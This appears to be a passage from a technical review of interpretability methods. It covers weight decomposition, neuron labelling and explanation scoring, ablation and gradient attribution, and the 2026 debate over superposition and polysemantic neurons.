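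The results are worse under adversarial ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. It rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths to 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore ruins the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues respond that full robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, because a long enough search can add up tiny effects from many idle pieces. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, which matters because they ultimately want to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. They also found that 14 pieces were enough to predict a closing angle bracket in one prompt when everything else was off, but this small set failed completely under adversarial ablation.

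Many pieces are nevertheless easy to describe. One in the second layer's query matrix is active on forms of the verb "to be". Another query piece and a key piece together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, and ablating the query piece sharply reduced that attention. Here the method has an advantage over studying heads one by one, since no single head contains the whole behaviour.

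Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They changed the direction that one piece writes, choosing a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and they admit that they picked a favourable case. The edit still shows that the description of the piece was accurate enough to guide a change to the model.

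VPD grew out of two earlier methods. Braun and colleagues first introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in which each component had as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered, kept the top few and trained them to reproduce the output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers, but each added component needed as much memory as the network. Later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced rank-one pieces, learned importance values and random ablation. VPD added the adversarial search and the penalty on frequently needed pieces.

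*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) ties the pieces to activations instead. Its method, ASPD, trains an encoder to describe the model's activations with a few active features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Each feature also switches one rank-one piece on or off. The active pieces must reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, so the training signal doesn't need to be backpropagated from the end of the model.

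Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Model | ASPD | VPD | VPD with the local training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 43% |
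| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 24% |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were nearly impossible to interpret. Cao and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the final output, but adding their local signal barely helped, so the link to activations probably explains more of the difference. ASPD's edits were also better targeted. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did. The figure for VPD was 0.9 times.

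ASPD achieves this by imposing fewer requirements. Its pieces need not add up to the original weights, and the output need not be preserved under every combination of removals, because Cao and colleagues found that such requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. A piece can therefore be readable and useful for editing without being a part of the original matrix in VPD's sense. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder, a readable substitute for an MLP layer, is a special case of their formulation, so ASPD falls partway between explaining weights and explaining activations.

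### Reading weights directly

All these methods need to run the network on data. Singular value decomposition needs only the matrix, which it splits into rank-one pieces:

W = Σ_i σ_i · u_i·v_iᵀ

Each v_i is again a direction read, each u_i is a direction written, and σ_i is the strength of the connection. The v_i are at right angles to one another, as are the u_i, which makes the split essentially unique. For the first layer of the exclusive-or network, the split gives the one piece described above, with strength 2. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black found that the singular directions of transformer weights often yield groups of related words when passed through the unembedding.

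However, a network's mechanisms need not be orthogonal, and real inputs may seldom use a direction with a large σ_i. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B by cutting each matrix into blocks of columns and decomposing the blocks separately. In the output matrix of a middle MLP layer, an output direction from a block captured on average 12.2 percentage points more of the layer's actual output than a random direction did, compared with 1.5 points for a direction from the whole matrix.

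The blocks can hardly be natural parts of the model. The columns of that matrix correspond to hidden neurons, whose order is arbitrary, so reordering them would change the blocks but not the model. Manvi and Tajreen also say that a direction that captures much of the output need not have a human meaning. Their results also limit the word-reading technique. They added a direction that an MLP layer writes to the model's activations and compared the effect on the next-token scores with what the unembedding predicted. The two had almost no correlation in the first six layers, but the correlation reached 0.91 in the last. A list of words read off an early layer's weights is therefore a poor guide to what those weights do.

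Language models have recently been used to read weights too. Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights alone which game the network had learned to play. GPT-6 Astra also raised another language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (November 2026), Ahmed asked whether language models read weights by following the computation or by relying on familiarity with public datasets. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, with no tools and no way to run the classifiers.

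When networks had been trained on CIFAR-10, Claude correctly identified the dataset and pointed to a real pattern in the output weights that separates vehicles from animals. After Ahmed reordered the outputs of one network, Claude found the vehicle group in its new place but still labelled the outputs in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it described cars and trucks as deer and horses. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and called the output for trees "frog". Some of Claude's arithmetic was excellent. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates.

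The reordering is a good control because it leaves the computation intact and changes only what could be recalled from memory. However, Ahmed ran most conditions only once, on a single model, and 125,000 numbers may be too many for any reader to follow without a calculator. Takehi and colleagues allowed code or test runs in several of their experiments. Other researchers have fine-tuned language models to read weights and let them use code for part of the arithmetic. These systems, called Weight Oracles, simulate small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on cases held back from training.

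## Explaining single neurons

A neuron is easier to study than a weight because it has an activation on every input, which researchers can record, predict or replace. They learn what makes a neuron fire by searching a dataset for the examples that activate it most, or by constructing an artificial input to maximize its activation. They can also change the activation, or calculate how sensitive the output is to it, to learn how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

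### Strongest examples and labelled images

The simplest way to explain a neuron is to run a dataset through the network and look at the examples that activate the neuron most strongly. According to Barez and colleagues, Andrej Karpathy, Jiwei Li and others did this by hand for recurrent text networks in 2015 and 2016, and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. With this method, a person has to examine each neuron, and the strongest examples often have several things in common. If the top ten photographs all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether the neuron detects the dogs or the grass.

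Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison for convolutional networks. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. For each neuron, the procedure finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It then enlarges the neuron's feature map to the size of the image, marks the pixels above that level as active, and compares them with the pixels of every concept:

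intersection over union = (pixels both active and in the concept) / (pixels active, in the concept, or both)

Suppose a neuron has 100 active pixels, a concept covers 120 pixels, and 60 pixels are in both. The union is 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 pixels, so the score is 60/160 = 0.375. The actual counts are sums over the whole dataset. The neuron gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, and Bau and colleagues call it a detector if the score exceeds 0.04. In this example, nine shared pixels would be enough to pass that low threshold, so a "dog detector" may fire mostly outside dogs.

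"Network Dissection" tested its automatic neuron labels with human raters, using a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes and only those neurons that people could describe consistently. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden, the labeled image dataset the method uses, has few labels for simple visual patterns. A neuron that detects something missing from the label set gets a low score or a misleading label.

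Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are the right thing to label. They treated the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer as axes and rotated them at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of neurons. The rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, even though a matching change to the next layer would leave the network's outputs the same. In this network, at least, individual neurons match human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do.

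### Logical combinations of concepts

A single label can also be too narrow. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended dissection to formulas built with "and", "or" and "not". In the example above, 40 active pixels lie outside the concept. If a second concept that doesn't overlap the first covers 50 pixels, 30 of them active, then "first or second" covers 90 of the neuron's active pixels. The union is 100 + 170 − 90 = 180 pixels, and the score rises from 0.375 to 0.5.

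There are too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring". A longer formula, which included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball stadiums and tennis courts but excluded football fields, raised the unit's score from 0.05 to 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports fields in general.

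An explanation's score can also improve when it joins unrelated concepts with a long "or". Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful ones still had odd formulas. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so a neuron that detects them was described as "cradle or autobus or fire escape", and a person had to recognise the rails.

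Mu and Andreas also studied a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher on inputs that activated well-explained neurons (a correlation of 0.31), but in the sentence network it tended to be lower (−0.60). A neuron can be easy to explain because it has learned a crude shortcut. They used such explanations to choose words or image patches that would change the networks' answers when inserted into an input. This is a useful test because it checks predictions based on the explanations against the networks' behaviour on new inputs.

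The 0.5% threshold ignores all but a neuron's strongest activations, so *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into ranges and finds a formula for each. Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that always finds the best formula, though only among those the available labels can express.

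### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can describe a neuron without a fixed list of concepts. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received five 64-token excerpts that strongly activated the neuron, along with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation. Given only the explanation and new text, GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 when they are unrelated.

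OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's response to them. Scores fell sharply when the model being explained was larger.

Neurons may also be a poor choice of unit in language models. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues took random directions in one layer's activations and adjusted them to raise the scores of their explanations. The adjusted directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some gap is expected because the procedure selected the directions for their scores, but one this large suggests that some directions are much easier to describe than the neurons. Bau and colleagues had compared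 neurons only with random directions.

A bad explanation can still get a high score. Each explanation is scored on only ten excerpts, five that excite the neuron strongly and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and is given the explanation "2000 and 2001". Five random excerpts will hardly ever contain "2001", so the mistake rarely lowers the score. The research group EleutherAI makes a similar point about a neuron that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every case where the neuron fires but also many where it doesn't, and simulation scoring rates such explanations too highly.

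Huang and colleagues therefore tested explanations on sentences chosen to expose both kinds of error. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. On average, 64% of the words and phrases that fitted an explanation activated its neuron, and 50% of those that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. Within this group, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate.

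*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a further problem with the scoring data. The released files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Chen tested a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity on every token of those five excerpts and none elsewhere. It scored 0.227 on average across 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule. But a score of 0.2 can be reached by knowing which excerpts excite the neuron, without knowing which tokens do.

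The explanations do contain some information. Chen gave them to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among stated answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 when they were shuffled between neurons. A simulation score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for shuffled explanations and the best score from a rule that doesn't use explanations.

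### Newer systems for describing neurons

Newer systems make repeated attempts to explain a neuron, instead of just one, and produce more than one description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses several language-model agents. One writes a broad explanation from the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, another splits it into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions together. A refinement agent then improves the description of each group over up to five rounds. In each round, it writes eight new versions, tests how well each predicts the neuron's activations, and builds on the best.

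In the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this refinement raised the average score from 0.453 to 0.508. Scores rose by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in all three models that Liu and colleagues tested. The system found about two concepts per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and about five in Llama. These results are modest evidence for refinement, because they compare the system with a version of itself that lacks refinement, and the agent had been using this kind of score to choose descriptions. The study also covered only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. The finding that one neuron often needs several descriptions probably matters more than the rise in score.

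For vision models, an agent can run experiments to explain a neuron. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system in which GPT-4V looks at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, guesses what the neuron detects, and tests the guess by generating or editing images and recording the neuron's response. It could, for example, remove the grass from a photograph of a dog. In one test, MAIA picked out neurons that detected dog breeds regardless of the background, and a simple classifier that used only those neurons did better on the test set than one that used all the neurons.

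More elaborate descriptions do not necessarily match the neuron better. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five description methods on 200 neurons from two image classifiers. Earlier studies had asked raters whether a description fitted the images that activated the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues instead asked raters which images contained the described concept, and used the answers to estimate how closely the concept's presence correlated with the neuron's activations over the entire dataset. To reduce the cost, they showed raters only 90 images per neuron, favouring those most informative about the correlation, and corrected for this selection statistically.

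| Method | How it describes a neuron | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Chooses the concept that best fits all activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations with a model trained on images and captions | 0.160 |
| MAIA | A language-model agent runs experiments | 0.125 |
| INVERT | Chooses the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.122 |
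| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models summarise the strongest images | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations did best even though it was limited here to a single concept from a fixed list. It can also use a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the result to its fitting the full range of activations, while the language-model methods describe only the strongest ones and often become too specific. The human study excluded network dissection because it had scored poorly in an automatic comparison. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the work, cautions that network dissection might do better on lower layers, whose patterns suit Broden's labels.

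All these scores measure how well a description predicts when a neuron fires. They don't measure how well it explains what the firing does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. Some recent systems therefore write a second description, of the neuron's effect on the model's output. *ADAG* (2026) tests this description by having a language model use it to predict which continuations of a prompt the neuron makes more or less likely.

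### Synthesized inputs

Feature synthesis constructs an input instead of searching for one. For an image network it solves

x* = the x that maximizes a(x) − λ·R(x)

where x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation (for a feature map, usually the average over all positions), R(x) is a penalty on unwanted images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the result, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats. The network's weights do not change.

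The neuron h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) from the exclusive-or network shows why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the search raises both inputs without limit, because a larger sum gives a larger activation. With the penalty x1² + x2² and λ = 0.25, the best input is (2, 2). With λ = 0.05, it is (10, 10). The neuron's weights make the two best inputs equal and positive, but their size depends on the researcher's choice of λ. The starting point also matters, because at (0, 0) the neuron is off and small changes to the inputs do not affect its activation, so the neuron gives the search no direction to follow.

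In image networks, an unconstrained search for images that excite a neuron produces pictures that look like noise but excite it strongly. Researchers therefore add regularization (penalties and other constraints that favour smooth or natural-looking images). The resulting pictures are easier to recognise but partly reflect a human preference about how images should look. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, raise the possibility that the network is sensitive to patterns that people cannot see and that regularization would hide.

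One study tested how much reference images help people predict what excites a feature map in Inception V1, a convolutional classifier. Participants saw the reference images and then two new photographs. They had to say which photograph excited the feature map more, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with natural images |
|---|---|---|
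| Full set, showing both strong and weak activation | 82% | 92% |
| One image, showing strong activation only | 65% | 73% |

Participants with no reference images did little better than chance, so the synthetic images were informative. The photographs were more informative, and participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than lay participants, and choosing feature maps that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference.

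The task somewhat favours natural references, because the images to be judged were photographs from the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs because that is what networks process in practice. They also chose pairs with extremely high and low activations, which makes the task as easy as possible, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary images. Oikarinen and colleagues mention a much larger 2023 study of this kind by Roland Zimmermann and others. According to its title, scale alone does not make vision models easier to interpret.

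The best evidence favours showing people ordinary photographs, rather than synthesized images, to help them predict a neuron's response to other photographs. Synthesis is still useful for questions that a dataset can't answer because, as Räuker and colleagues note, it doesn't depend on which examples are in the dataset. If every dog in the dataset stands on grass, a synthesized image that contains only grass texture would count against the label "dog". Adding a term to the objective that rewards differences among a batch of images can also help show whether quite different pictures excite the same neuron.

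### Ablation and perturbation

Ablation gives evidence about causes because the researcher runs the same network on the same input twice and changes only one value. Any difference in the output must come from that change. Comparing different photographs can't isolate the effect of one value, because thousands of other activations differ too.

The conclusion we can draw about a neuron depends on how we change its activation. If removing the activation makes a classifier miss dogs, the activation was necessary for recognizing them in those images. If raising it makes the classifier report dogs where there are none, the activation is enough to produce that answer in those cases. Copying in the neuron's activation from another input, as Cirillo and colleagues did with a whole MLP layer, has the advantage of using a value the network really produces.

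Bills and colleagues used ablation to judge explanations as well. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation, which contains no information about the text:

ablation score = 1 − (change caused by the predictions) / (change caused by the average)

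If replacing the neuron's activations with the predictions shifts the model's output probabilities by 0.02, and replacing them with their average shifts the probabilities by 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. This score gives more weight to errors that affect the model's behaviour. Calculating it for every neuron would have taken too much compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

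Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL by copying activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tasks involving numbers, verb tenses, times and places, using groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept. On most tasks, copying these neurons' activations had about as much effect as copying those of randomly chosen neurons. Neurons selected because their activations tracked the concept had a much larger effect.

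Swapping one neuron did not produce the expected change in any task tested. The method can detect effects, since swapping all the neurons in the first MLP layer had a strong effect. The 20% of these neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for about 80% of that effect, so the concepts seem to be spread over hundreds of neurons. This is a serious problem for explaining single neurons in a language model, because a neuron's description may be roughly right even though changing the neuron does almost nothing.

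A null result from changing a neuron is weaker evidence than a positive one. Räuker and colleagues point out that the effect of changing a neuron depends on the input and on which other neurons have changed, and another neuron may perform the same function when the first is removed. One remedy is to average a neuron's effect over many combinations of ablations of other neurons.

### Gradient attribution to neurons

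Ablating every neuron in GPT-2 XL separately would take 307,200 runs for each text. Gradient attribution estimates all these effects from one ordinary run and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to find slopes. For a neuron with activation a and a network output y, a common version is

attribution = a · (∂y/∂a)

The slope ∂y/∂a measures how fast the output y changes for small changes in the neuron's activation a. Multiplying the slope by a estimates the neuron's contribution compared with an activation of zero. Removing the neuron should therefore change the output by about the same amount, with the opposite sign.

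The estimate is exact if the output is a linear function of the activation. Otherwise, it can be badly wrong, as in the last two rows.

| Output | Activation | Slope | Predicted change on removal | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 − 2·h2, on input (1, 1), removing h2 | 1 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| ReLU(1 − a) | 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ReLU(a − 2) | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In the second row, the neuron holds the output at zero. A slightly smaller activation would still hold it there, so the slope is zero and the neuron gets an attribution of zero despite its effect. In the third row, the slope applies only while the activation is above 2, but the estimate uses it all the way down to zero. Averaging the slope over many values between zero and the actual activation would correct both rows, but requires more computation.

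Räuker and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the linear approximation behind them, and that they can't directly show causes. A gradient accurately describes the effect of a very small change to a neuron, but removing the neuron is a large change. Gradients are most sensibly used to choose which neurons to test. Researchers have used them to narrow the search for where a language model stores a fact, and can then ablate the few hundred most promising neurons individually.

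### Four methods on one neuron

Unit 106, the neuron that dissection labelled "bullring", is a good case for combining the methods. The dataset evidence suggests that it detects sports fields other than football fields, but a score of 0.17 leaves much of its activity unexplained.

If this description is right, synthesis should produce images that look like a playing field. If it produced only white lines on a flat surface, "painted lines" would be a better description, and photographs of car parks would be a good test of it. Ablating the neuron should make the classifier worse at recognising baseball stadiums and tennis courts but not kitchens. The neuron's attribution should be positive for the sports scenes' scores and close to zero for the kitchen score.

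The attribution and ablation results would not be independent. Unit 106 is in the final convolutional layer, where the network averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum to get the score for each scene. The score is therefore linear in the unit's average activation, so attribution and ablation to zero must give the same number. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the two could disagree, so agreement would indicate that the linear approximation is adequate on the tested images.

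If all four agreed, they would establish that sports fields excite unit 106 and that the classifier uses its activation to recognise them, at least on images like those tested. An engineer could then predict what deleting the unit would break. However, other units might also detect sports fields, and unit 106 might respond to something else when its activation is below the 0.5% threshold. To learn how the network recognises a field, a researcher would have to trace the connections into unit 106 from earlier layers.

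## Neurons that respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated features, so an engineer who deletes it to remove one behaviour may damage another. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier Inception V1, which fires on cat faces and on the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Anthropic (2023) found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

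Many researchers came to explain such neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, and began studying learned sets of directions instead of individual neurons. In autumn 2026 several groups argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early.

### Polysemanticity, superposition and entanglement

Polysemanticity concerns what one neuron responds to. Superposition and entanglement concern how a whole layer stores its features, and either can make neurons polysemantic.

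Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, whose strengths x1 and x2 are never negative:

n1 = x1 + 2·x2

n2 = 2·x1 + x2

Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' strengths can still be recovered exactly as x1 = (2·n2 − n1)/3 and x2 = (2·n1 − n2)/3, even when both features are active. This is called entanglement, where the layer has room for every feature but the features do not line up with its neurons. Bau and colleagues in effect entangled a real layer when they rotated its neurons at random, and reversing the rotation would have restored all the lost detectors.

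If the same two neurons also represent a third feature, the layer will sometimes get a feature wrong, because no formula can recover three independent numbers from two. Representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition, and it works only if the errors are rare or small.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because nobody has found the right description of it, as with the vertical-rail detector that Mu and Andreas found.

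### The argument for superposition

The argument has three premises. First, a network could use more features than it has neurons. Second, features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Most photographs, for example, contain no pool table. Third, features interfere little with each other if their directions are nearly at right angles. If all three premises hold, a network makes fewer errors by overlapping its features than by giving a neuron to each of a few and ignoring the rest. Training should then favour overlap, which produces polysemantic neurons. Any features that seldom occur together can share a neuron, so the sharing may follow no pattern that a person would recognise.

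Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Give A, B and C directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores an input by adding up the directions of its active features. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction and applying ReLU. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the other two.

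| Active features | Stored vector | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only A active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the reading is exact. With A and B active, each reduces the other's reading by 0.5, so both come out at half strength. With all three active, they cancel and every reading is zero.

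Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If three features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, then about 1% of the inputs with at least one active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, the figure is 57%.

Larger layers can hold far more features with little overlap. Two random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of the original transformer's token vectors, typically have a dot product of about 0.04. Twenty other active features would disturb a reading by about 0.2, which is tolerable when the feature itself contributes 1. Five hundred would disturb it by about 1, enough to obscure the feature. Low interference therefore depends partly on sparsity.

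### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether networks would find such arrangements by themselves. They began from the observation that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models. Their small networks had to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·W·x + b)

Here x lists the feature strengths, each column of W is the direction given to one feature, and b is a list of biases. The example above is this network with three columns in W and no bias.

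When most features were active at once, the networks kept as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the others. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, in regular arrangements such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version with 400 features and only 30 neurons. Those "neurons" had no non-linear function, so the result is more about overlapping directions than about neurons. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network to compute absolute values. Single neurons again represented several features when the features were sparse.

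These experiments are good evidence that superposition follows from the premises, but not that real networks have fewer dimensions than features they could use. Elhage and colleagues chose the numbers of features and dimensions in their experiments, and nobody knows how many features a language model could use.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that sparse inputs favour readable neurons unless there are too few neurons. It assumes sparse inputs and non-negative activations, and proves that in the statistically best code each neuron then matches one underlying variable. With too few neurons, the best code spreads the variables over many of them.

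### The cat-and-car neuron reread

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made 4e:55 famous. In October 2026, he withdrew that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that the neuron detects a V shape found in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The pool table is better evidence for the V shape than another pointed animal would be, since neither "cat" nor "car" predicts it. But it is easy to find a shared feature in a set of pictures after seeing them, so a stricter test would compare how well "V shape" and "cat or car" predict the activation over a large set of new images. Cammarata revised the essay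 on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This more modest claim gives a reason for the grouping, but a later layer still has to distinguish cats from cars.

The 2020 paper's evidence for superposition came from a different part of the network, where a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had supposed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same form. This removes an example of superposition but doesn't refute any of the three premises.

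Retraining tests the effect of a shortage more directly. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original Inception V1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the model's size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

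If that holds up, a network with too few neurons can drop detail instead of overlapping features, so the shortage premise could be true without leading to superposition. The toy networks could also drop detail, but did so only when features were frequently active. This leaves open why a real image network would do so when its features are sparse. The percentages also depend on Cammarata's own judgement of what is easy to interpret, and the essay calls the research informal.

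Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an explanation for the remaining neurons with several meanings. During training, a neuron starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects, and after several such steps it can respond to very different things. One language neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the examples that activate the neuron most strongly late in training would look arbitrary, though each step was small.

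Under superposition, features share a neuron only because they seldom coincide, so saved copies of the network from different points in training should show unrelated meanings appearing in the neuron. Under recursive generalization, the neuron branches, so the copies should show intermediate steps. Cammarata reports finding such steps in the least legible neurons, even when retraining the original Inception V1.

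### What the audits counted

Cammarata also estimated how many neurons in language models have one job. The estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open model, counts poles instead of neurons. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the same input x with separate weights g and u:

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and its output is called the gate. The gate is multiplied by another factor that can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and each sign is called a pole.

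Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron whose two poles have unrelated functions counts as two single-function poles, so the share of neurons with a single function must be below 90%. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole.

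News reports compare these figures with the 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI's 2023 project found interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports a new audit of the same model.

| Audit | Model | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | Neurons found interpretable from automatic explanations | 1.7% |
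| 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B, preliminary sample | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

In the 2023 procedure, a neuron could fail because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation, or because the neuron's weak activations didn't fit a good one. The new audits test whether a neuron's activations, chiefly the strong ones, have one main meaning, and the auditors have much better tools. The blogger thezvi rightly objects in *I Can See Everything* that the earlier 1.7% and the later 90% are not directly comparable. The re-audit of GPT-2 XL keeps the model the same, but the standard for passing still changed. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% figure is only about four points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning.

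Cammarata concedes that the figure varies with how many weak activations are included, and advises readers to treat it as a rough guide. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him.

### Tests by ablation and prediction

A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of this judgement with measurement. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the model spread each feature thinly over many neurons, this should have raised the loss more.

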